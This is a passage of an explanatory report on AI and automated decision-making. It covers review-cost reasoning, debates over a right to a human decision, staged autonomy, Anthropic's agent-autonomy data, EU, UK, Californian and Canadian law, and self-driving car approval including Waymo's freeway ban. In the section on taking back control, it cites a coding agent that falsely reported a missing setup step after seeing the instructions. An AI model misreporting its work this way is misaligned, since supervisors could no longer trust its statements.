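The sum also adds the agency's spending on review to harm that falls mostly on the family. An agency that counted only its own losses would set H, the harm from an error, very low. HMRC's compensation averaged about £63 per recipient, and if an agency used that figure for H, hardly any review would seem worthwhile. Interface argues that as users lose control over an AI agent, responsibility should move to its developers, who would then have a financial reason to count the harm properly.

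Errors with a common cause are another problem. The expected total is the same whether 200 errors are spread over a year or all occur in one week, but 200 families complaining at once may overwhelm the staff who correct mistakes. The catch rate may also fall sharply, because a reviewer who looks at the same faulty airline record as the software is likely to make the same mistake.

Finally, a rare catastrophe can account for most of the expected cost even if it never appears in the data. A one-in-a-million chance of a €1 billion loss adds €1,000 to the expected cost of every decision, ten times the €100 from ordinary errors in the example. No agency could measure such a small probability in a trial. For systems that could cause a disaster, the estimate of H and the choice of safeguards matter more than the break-even rate.

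### Four views of who should decide

Mitchell and colleagues, researchers at Hugging Face, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance. They reviewed agent products and research, and considered how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that several risks grow as people give up control, and found no clear benefit from giving up all of it. Developers of less autonomous agents control which code the agents can use and can block dangerous functions, but an agent that writes new code could cause a security breach its developers never foresaw. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews went to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing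 different warning systems.

This position is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not rule out a coding agent that stays within a sealed environment, or a conventional program that stops benefits overnight with no human involved. It also rests on a qualitative review, which can identify plausible harms but not measure how often they occur. Supporters of artificial general intelligence reply that highly autonomous systems could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such systems should remain under some human control.

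Other writers want autonomy to depend on risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets the maximum autonomy for an action from its consequences, reversibility, time pressure, exposure to opponents and how easily an independent check can verify it. Zheng and colleagues' procedure at ExxonMobil similarly lowers an agent's authority until the risk is acceptable. The case for this approach is that a uniform rule wastes reviewers' time on harmless actions. Its weakness is that the organisation estimating the risk is often the one that would save money by automating. HMRC's staff dropped the early payroll check without any formal risk assessment.

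A third group would give each decision to whichever of a human or a machine makes it more accurately. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese argues that if machines do better in the ways that matter, there is at least an initial case against a right to a worse decision by a human. He adds that many people prefer automated services. By his account, eBay's automated dispute system works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He accepts that people may still do better in unique cases and at fundamental choices of value, and he wants governments to test and audit the software thoroughly.

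Defenders of a right to a human decision say that accuracy is not enough. Josiah Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, propose a qualified human right covering decisions such as criminal sentences, welfare eligibility and priority for medical treatment. AI should not make some of these decisions at all. For others, the affected person should be able to opt out or appeal to a human. They give three reasons:

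- A person should receive the reasons that actually produced the decision. The AI system Lex Machina predicts the results of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers, but it relies partly on the names of the judge and the parties, which cannot justify a ruling.
- Someone who considered the particular case should answer for the result.
- A human judge shares the vulnerabilities of the person being judged, so mercy from that judge expresses sympathy that a machine cannot feel.

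Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a person who receives a life sentence, or loses cover for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who understands what the decision means for that person's life and takes responsibility for it. In Susienka's view, this holds even if human experts agree that the machine's answer was correct. The argument mainly concerns people such as doctors and judges, who have duties to particular patients or defendants.

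### Huq's case against the right

Huq's article argues against a right to a human decision, although Susienka lists Huq among its supporters. Huq observes that people design every machine-learning system, so a right to "some" human involvement would mean little unless it required a person to review the case after the machine has classified someone. Huq then looks for a general justification for such a right and finds none.

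Huq doubts that human decisions are easier to understand than an algorithm's, since a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court just as baffling. Human decisions do not always respect people's dignity either. Welfare claimants may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger quickly judge their lives, and some might prefer an impersonal machine. Huq also argues that mercy cannot be the basis of a right, because nobody is entitled to it.

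The objection most relevant to the review formula is Huq's, that human review can be "undue process". If the machine is fairly accurate, a reviewer may introduce more errors than they remove. This happens in the worked example when the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, but with a catch rate of 60%, review reduces wrong decisions from 200 to 129. The objection is therefore a good reason to test reviewers, but not to conclude that review generally fails.

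Huq also discusses a case that seems to support the right. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that review helped her, but warns against judging a permanent right by its benefit in one case. Huq thinks a better response is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system with sound data that meets common industry standards. Better data might have prevented Taylor's problem. But until the data improve, a claimant in her position needs someone to correct the record, and she may be the only person who knows it is wrong.

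Susienka objects even if the machine is right, so Huq's points about accuracy do not answer the objection. Huq's point about dignity is more relevant, because a hurried official who approves a list of refusals does not give claimants the recognition that Susienka wants for them. Susienka partly agrees, and doubts that a power to override the machine is enough, since officials will be reluctant to use it. The right would therefore require officials with time to consider each person, which is feasible for life sentences but probably not for tens of thousands of benefit checks. Susienka, like Ober and Tasioulas, leaves the exact list of protected decisions to public debate.

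In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026), another lawyer, rejects the right but shares much of the concern behind it. He concludes that the version in EU data protection law has "failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. He proposes involving people before, after and above the loop, as well as in it.

Suppose software has proved more accurate than officials at deciding housing benefit, and the agency can reverse the software's decisions within a day. Coglianese would let the software decide. So would someone who sets autonomy by risk, if the reversals work. Mitchell and colleagues' argument against full autonomy would not apply, because the software does not write its own code. Ober and Tasioulas would still want claimants to be able to choose a human decision or appeal to one. More accuracy data could change the minds of Coglianese and the person who sets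 autonomy by risk, but not Ober and Tasioulas, whose objection is closer to what Chesterman calls legitimacy than to risk.

A practical compromise is to have software make the first decision and a person hear appeals. The agency keeps most of the savings, and claimants can still reach a human. This is reasonable for reversible decisions, as long as claimants know they can appeal and receive their money while they wait. It is inadequate for decisions such as prison sentences, because a successful appeal cannot give back time already served.

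### Expanding autonomy in stages

An organisation rarely knows in advance how often the software will make errors or how often those errors will be caught, so it should increase autonomy gradually. In the first stage the software only advises. Staff should decide some cases before they see its recommendation, because seeing it first may influence them and make the software look more accurate than it is. The organisation then investigates the cases where staff and software disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed, since both may be wrong.

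The trial has to be large enough to estimate the software's error rate precisely. If the software makes 10 errors in 500 decisions, its measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.7%. With the other figures from the worked example, the break-even catch rate could be from about 21% to more than 80%. That range is too wide to show whether a reviewer is worth adding. With 100 errors in 5,000 decisions, the range narrows to about 32–49%.

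Next comes a limited release, in which the software acts by itself on a small set of cases. A benefit agency might start with restoring payments in one region, with a daily limit and a random sample for staff to check. It should write down the criteria for moving up beforehand, so that pressure to save money does not lower them later. The criteria might include:

- a maximum error rate, for each group of claimants as well as overall
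- a minimum number of decisions
- a maximum time for correcting a mistake
- no serious harm that remains unexplained

A record without serious errors can still be weak evidence that such errors are rare. After 3,000 decisions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 decisions without a serious error.

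An organisation that gives an AI system more autonomy for one action should not automatically give it more for others. Trial results apply only to the arrangement tested. HMRC's pilot used experienced staff who searched payroll records before contacting anyone. The full programme used temporary staff and postponed the search, so the pilot was poor evidence of how the programme would perform. An organisation should run a new trial when it changes the model, adds a data source or uses a different group of reviewers.

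The organisation also needs rules for when to reduce the system's autonomy. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the instructions for that step. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later statements more closely or let it continue. A benefit agency could reasonably suspend an automated action after any serious unexplained harm, and restore human approval if the error rate exceeds its limit. Reducing autonomy should require less evidence than increasing it, because a few weeks of unnecessary review usually do less harm than a few weeks of wrongly stopped payments.

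Taking back control does not remove the risk, since the same paper notes that AI suggestions can still cause incidents when a person is directing the work. Staff must also remain able to do the job. Ober and Tasioulas warn that judges who leave decisions to AI could lose the skill of judging, and the same could happen to benefit officials. An agency that plans to fall back on its staff should therefore, from the beginning, keep giving them some cases to decide.

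### How much autonomy users give agents

The best recent data on how much autonomy people give AI agents come from Anthropic, a company that sells such agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used Claude Code about 750 times did so in more than 40%.

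Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, they may also have been attempting harder tasks. The agent contributed to its own supervision by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

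Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It compares these times with a test by the research organisation METR, in which Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But the model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time, and few organisations would accept that failure rate from an unsupervised agent. The data also predate the agents of late 2026, which may well run for longer. People already use these tools heavily. Average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week in a later Anthropic report, which covered about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

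Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though this figure is probably too high because Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

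Anthropic argues from these results that governments should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Approval fatigue supports this argument. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and nearly half of the actions it examined were in software engineering, where users can test the agent's work before relying on it. An official cannot test a benefit suspension in this way, and the claimant, who is not the agent's user, cannot interrupt the agent.

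## When the law requires a human decision about a person

Even if an organisation has worked out the best level of autonomy for its software, the law may require a person to make the decision or to review it on request. Legislators have used five main techniques. The European Union bans software from making important decisions about people by itself, with some exceptions. The United Kingdom permits most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. California lets people opt out of them, unless the business offers an appeal to a human. Canada's federal government requires more human involvement as the possible impact of the decision grows. A separate Californian law reserves one kind of health insurance decision for clinicians.

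If an official clicking "approve" is enough to make a decision count as human, an organisation can avoid most of the rules in these laws by employing someone to do only that.

### The European Union's ban

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The leading judgment on it is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that the article is a "prohibition in principle", so an organisation can break it even if the affected person never objects.

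To find out whether the ban applies, an organisation can work through six questions:

1. Is there a decision about a person? The CJEU reads the word broadly, so a calculated score can be enough.
2. Is the decision "based solely on automated processing"? This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or work performance.
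3. Does it have a legal effect on the person, or affect them in a similarly significant way? The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.
4. If the answer to all three is yes, does an exception apply? There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.
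5. Are there safeguards? An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide for the same three rights, and for measures to reduce errors and discrimination.
6. Does the decision use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin? If so, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

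If software at an EU benefit agency stopped someone's payments overnight, the decision would meet the first three conditions. The agency has no contract with the claimant, and consent would mean little from someone who needs the money, so the agency would need a law that authorises the automated decision and protects claimants. A private lender can also argue that an instant decision is necessary for the loan contract, or ask the applicant to consent.

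### When a credit score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

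The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. If it was not, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to OQ, because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

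The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected applicants before any bank employee reviewed their applications. Such a credit agency must qualify for one of the three exceptions and give people meaningful information about the logic behind their scores.

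It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. The finding about "almost all cases" came from the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and the CJEU did not set a percentage. The case would be harder if banks refused only 70% of applicants with low scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but nearly always follow the score. This reading is reasonable, though the CJEU did not examine what the staff did.

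The judgment also relies on the score coming from a separate credit agency. If a benefit agency calculates and uses its own risk score, it can explain the score itself, so the gap that worried the CJEU does not arise. A court would probably ask instead whether the agency's officials made a real decision.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The CJEU returned the case to the Wiesbaden court, which, as the law firm Michalsons notes, had to decide whether a German exemption allows the scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces it.

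### The proposed amendment to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new article would say that organisations "may" make solely automated decisions if one of the three existing exceptions applies, and would no longer be worded as a right. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition into a conditional permission.

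The second change would probably matter more in practice. An organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a lender whose employees could assess applications may struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, it could automate the assessment but would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

EU governments, which negotiate in the Council, have changed their position more than once. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that a first compromise text had dropped the Article 22 changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text dated 21 May, brought some of them back. It again worded Article 22 as a right but seems to have kept the looser contract test, since its introductory notes state that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could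 also make it.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes its main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. Final negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun by 23 November, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. The responsible commissioner hoped Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to one of its members expected it to take longer. The original Article 22 therefore remains the law, and a lender should not redesign its process around the amendment yet.

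### The United Kingdom's permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK's version of the GDPR. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now let software alone make most of their significant decisions about people. The main remaining restrictions are on decisions based on sensitive data, which still require either explicit consent or a basis in law or contract combined with a substantial public interest.

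An organisation that makes a significant decision about a person using software alone must tell them about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

In the EU, a lender that wants to refuse loans automatically must first show that automation is necessary for the contract, find a law that authorises it or obtain the applicant's explicit consent. In the UK, the lender can usually rely on its legitimate interest in lending efficiently, as it would for other uses of personal data. Refused applicants in both places can normally ask for a person to look at the case, but UK applicants depend more on that request because the lender did not first have to justify deciding without a person.

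Supporters of the UK approach can argue that few people want an official to study every routine application, and that anyone who wants an official to study theirs can ask. Coglianese similarly argues that people often prefer automated services. The argument for the UK approach is weaker when people do not know why they lost or are too ill or busy to respond, because a human may never see their cases.

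Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. The Secretary of State can also specify by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described meaningful involvement in AI guidance it issued before Parliament passed the 2025 Act. It advised that reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation against the other available information, and should have the authority and competence to reject it. A routine sign-off is not enough. The regulator has been preparing new guidance for the Act, so organisations should check for a newer version before relying on this one.

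HMRC's claim that its Child Benefit programme did not use automated decision-making would be harder to defend under this wording. HMRC staff suspended each payment by hand but without the payroll evidence, so a claimant could argue that the staff had too little information to be meaningfully involved. HMRC made the original suspensions before the new articles took effect, so the programme will not settle whether that argument is correct.

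### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency has made regulations on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decisions. The regulations cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

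The regulations apply only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as a minimum annual revenue, so they do not cover a public benefit agency. The privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial and medical privacy laws already cover, so many bank loans and hospital decisions will fall outside the regulations even though lending and health care are on the list.

A covered business must notify people before it uses the technology on them and let them opt out. If someone opts out, the business must make the decision another way. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the technology's output, consider it together with other relevant information, including anything the person submits, and have the authority to change the decision.

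Most businesses will probably prefer to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out. Suppose a landlord's software assesses 10,000 rental applications and rejects 2,000. If 5% of all applicants opted out, staff would have to assess 500 applications from scratch. If 10% of the rejected applicants appealed, staff would review only 200. An appeal is worse than an opt-out for the applicant in that another tenant may have taken the flat by the time the reviewer decides, and the reviewer already knows that the software rejected the application.

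Under a further exception, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The same exception covers admission to educational programmes, and a similar one covers allocating work and setting pay. An applicant rejected by a screening program may therefore have no right under these regulations to have a person consider the application. How well the employer tests the tool is especially important, because a faulty tool would not qualify for the exception.

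The agency also narrowed the rules while drafting them. An earlier draft covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which resembles the CJEU's test of whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It probably wouldn't cover a decision by a qualified employee who reads the whole file but nearly always follows the score.

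### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements for human involvement on a decision's possible impact. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, introduced the directive in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. It binds most federal departments but does not cover private lenders or employers. Because it is a government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, a breach does not automatically entitle a claimant to compensation.

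Before using a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project, the software, the data and the decision's effects on people. The answers produce an impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum:

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The software |
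| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The software |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and continuing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and permanent | A person |

The questionnaire also gives points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting affected groups, checking data quality and providing a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of these mitigation points can deduct 15% from its raw impact score, but there is no deduction below that threshold.

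Suppose a Canadian department wanted to use the software from the benefit example to stop payments overnight. The score would be higher because the software replaces an official's judgement, many claimants are vulnerable, the decision affects their income and the data come from several sources. The department's ability to explain the matching rule and repay the money later would lower it. The actual score would depend on the detailed answers, but suppose it came to 58%.

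| | Weaker mitigation | Stronger mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 58% | 58% |
| Share of mitigation points earned | 70% | 85% |
| Deduction | None | 15% of 58, or 8.7 percentage points |
| Final score | 58% | 49.3% |
| Level | III | II |
| Who may stop the payment | An official | The software alone |

With the stronger safeguards, the department could remove the official from the decision, which is defensible if the safeguards prevent errors or correct them quickly. But the department may also get credit on the questionnaire for a consultation that did nothing to improve the data. The deduction matters most for systems with raw scores between 51% and about 59%, because it can move them below Level III.

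Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, although they generally have to publish the results. A department that wants to automate has a reason to describe the effects as reversible, and an outside reader may not be able to tell whether they are. In the example, the department should base its answer on how long it takes to restore a payment and what happens to claimants meanwhile. If restoring a payment takes six weeks, eventual payment of the arrears is weak evidence that the impact is short-term.

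### Decisions reserved for clinicians

Health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

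The law allows insurers to use AI in these reviews, and an insurer could have software approve straightforward requests immediately. It makes sense to require a clinician only for denials, because a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

The requirement for a human decision covers disputes about medical necessity but not every reason for refusing a claim, such as that the policy excludes the treatment. Because it is a state insurance law, it also generally does not apply to employers that pay for their workers' health care directly. Federal law governs those plans.

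Requiring a doctor to make a decision does not guarantee that the doctor will study the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a program that identified mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna responded that the process helped it pay for common, inexpensive procedures faster. But a doctor cannot consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A Californian insurer that used this process today to deny requests as medically unnecessary would probably breach SB 1120, even if a doctor had approved every denial.

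### Testing a nominal reviewer

Suppose that a reviewer receives 400 files a day, or one about every 70 seconds over eight hours. The screen shows the software's recommendation but none of the evidence. The reviewer is allowed to reject recommendations and does so in one case out of 200. The five laws treat this arrangement differently:

| Law | Does adding this reviewer avoid the rule? | Reason |
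|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not | Token involvement does not make a decision human, and under SCHUFA a score from another company can itself be the decision |
| UK 2025 Act | Probably not | The reviewer has too little information for meaningful involvement |
| California's automated decision rules | No | The reviewer does not analyse other relevant information |
| Canada's directive | No, but the reviewer may nominally meet the Level III requirement | The directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them |
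| SB 1120 | No, even if the reviewer is a doctor | The doctor has not considered the patient's history and circumstances |

The most obvious way for an organisation to avoid Article 22 is to argue that its decision was not based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities tried to limit this argument in guidelines issued in 2018, which advise that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA judgment helps the person affected when the score comes from another company, but an organisation that produces its own scores could still argue that its reviewers contributed enough for the article not to apply.

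California's definition is more precise, so it is easier for a business to comply with but also easier to get around. If the business showed the reviewer the full file and trained them to interpret the score, it could claim to meet the definition. Seventy seconds might still be too short to analyse a complicated application, but the regulations do not set a minimum time.

Canada avoids the argument about scope by covering software that only assists officials, so a department cannot avoid the questionnaire by adding a reviewer. Once the score reaches Level III, a person must make the final decision, but a rushed official could formally meet that requirement without properly considering the case. SB 1120 goes further by specifying what the clinician has to consider, though a regulator would need records of the reviews to prove that a clinician had not done so.

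A reviewer who rejects few recommendations may still be reviewing them carefully. If the software is right in 99.5% of cases, a careful reviewer should reject only about one recommendation in 200. Better evidence of whether the review is nominal is the information on the reviewer's screen, the time available and what happened in cases where the software was wrong. Under the GDPR, the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so it should keep records of all three. The affected person will rarely have access to those records.

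A person can also lose some rights when a human is genuinely involved. Once an official has made a real decision, the EU and UK safeguards for solely automated decisions no longer apply, including the right to human intervention. If the official makes a mistake, the claimant has to use the ordinary complaint or appeal process, and can separately ask the agency to correct inaccurate data.

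## How vehicles, medical devices and weapons are approved for autonomous use

An authority usually has to approve the autonomous use of a car, medical device or weapon before anyone relies on it. The approval covers stated conditions, such as certain roads, patients or targets, and the authority can narrow them later. By contrast, the laws on decisions about people mostly let organisations choose how much to automate, and give the affected person rights afterwards.

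### Authorising a self-driving car in Britain

Britain has two statutes on self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out which vehicles may drive themselves and who is responsible for how they drive. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets out who pays when one of them crashes. The 2018 Act is already in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains, but much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations that the government is still preparing.

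Under the 2024 Act, a car must first pass a self-driving test. Its maker must have designed it to travel with nobody controlling it and nobody monitoring the road in order to intervene, so a car whose driver has to keep watching the road fails. The car must also be able to travel this way safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as meeting an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a car can pass without being perfect.

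Ministers must publish safety principles that explain what is acceptable, and these must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

If the car passes, the government authorises specific self-driving features for use in specific places and circumstances, such as motorways in daylight. Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The entity must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to meet its obligations for as long as the authorisation lasts. It commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or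 is seriously injured as a result.

Some cars will still need a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence through the way it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive, so they cannot be drunk even when the car is driving itself. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes the self-driving entity as primarily responsible for the offences instead. In practice, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault or compensate people, and change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

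The immunity can end during a journey. When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the user to take over within a set period. The user must be able to notice the request and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely during that period and respond safely if the user does not take over, for example by stopping. Once the period ends, the user is legally the driver again. Someone who has fallen asleep could therefore become responsible for the car without noticing the request.

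### The insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures, even if nobody was careless. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or the owner caused the crash. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

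Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, who suffers losses of £40,000. A court finds that the cyclist was 25% to blame for riding without lights, so the car's insurer pays £30,000. If a faulty sensor caused the car's share of the accident, the insurer can claim the £30,000 from the sensor's manufacturer. That claim might take years, but the cyclist does not have to wait for it.

The rule has limits:

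- The victim still has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident.
- The insurer does not have to pay for damage to the car itself.
- It owes nothing to a person in charge of the car if the accident happened only because they carelessly let it start driving itself when it should not have.
- If a policyholder tampers with the software or knowingly fails to install a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to pay them. It must still pay other victims, and can recover that money from the policyholder.

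Liability gives manufacturers a reason to make safe cars only if insurers pursue them. An insurer might decide that an expert investigation of a neural network would cost more than a £30,000 claim is worth. It would then pay the cyclist the same amount but pass the cost on to motorists through higher premiums.

### The British timetable

When the 2024 Act passed, ministers hoped for cars without safety drivers as early as 2026. Auto Express's *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* (2025) reported that the Department for Transport had since moved full implementation to the second half of 2027. The department's consultation on the detailed rules ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* also gives 2027 as the target,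 and Carrilho's overview, updated in September 2026, reports no further delay.

Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the government has been able to issue permits for automated passenger services since 15 May 2026, an early start for this part of the Act. A company with a permit can run a driverless taxi service without complying with the ordinary taxi rules, but it needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Private motorists cannot yet rely on the user-in-charge immunity, and anyone who buys a car with advanced driver assistance today is still its driver.

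### Waymo and the California permits

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the states decide whether the vehicles may operate without a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. The applicant describes the conditions in which its cars can drive and certifies that it has tested the cars in those conditions.

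On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV had already imposed corrective measures, but Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

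The DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from California freeways but did not cancel its permits. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo has solved the problem. Because the order covers driverless vehicles, Waymo can probably still test on freeways with a safety driver, which would help it gather evidence of a solution.

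California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year. The same software drives the cars in every city, so a fault that regulators find in one state is likely to exist in the others. Under the state-permit model, other states must either rely on the company to act on the fault or issue their own orders.

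Six days after the order, Waymo's overall safety record still looked very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, described the design in an earlier version of the comparison, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crash data from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. They estimated the human crash rate from police records for the same areas, adjusting it for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash, whoever was to blame. Outside researchers can check much of this because the crash reports are public, but the estimated size of the benefit depends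 partly on the adjustment for unreported crashes.

The comparison is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people overall, but weaker evidence about deaths. At the average American rate of slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The comparison is also weak evidence about freeways, since the 2025 version covered only ordinary streets. A car that enters a construction closure without hitting anyone does not appear in the injury figures, although it could have killed a road worker. The DMV could therefore accept Waymo's 82% figure and still be right to close the freeways to its cars.

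### Devices that diagnose without a doctor

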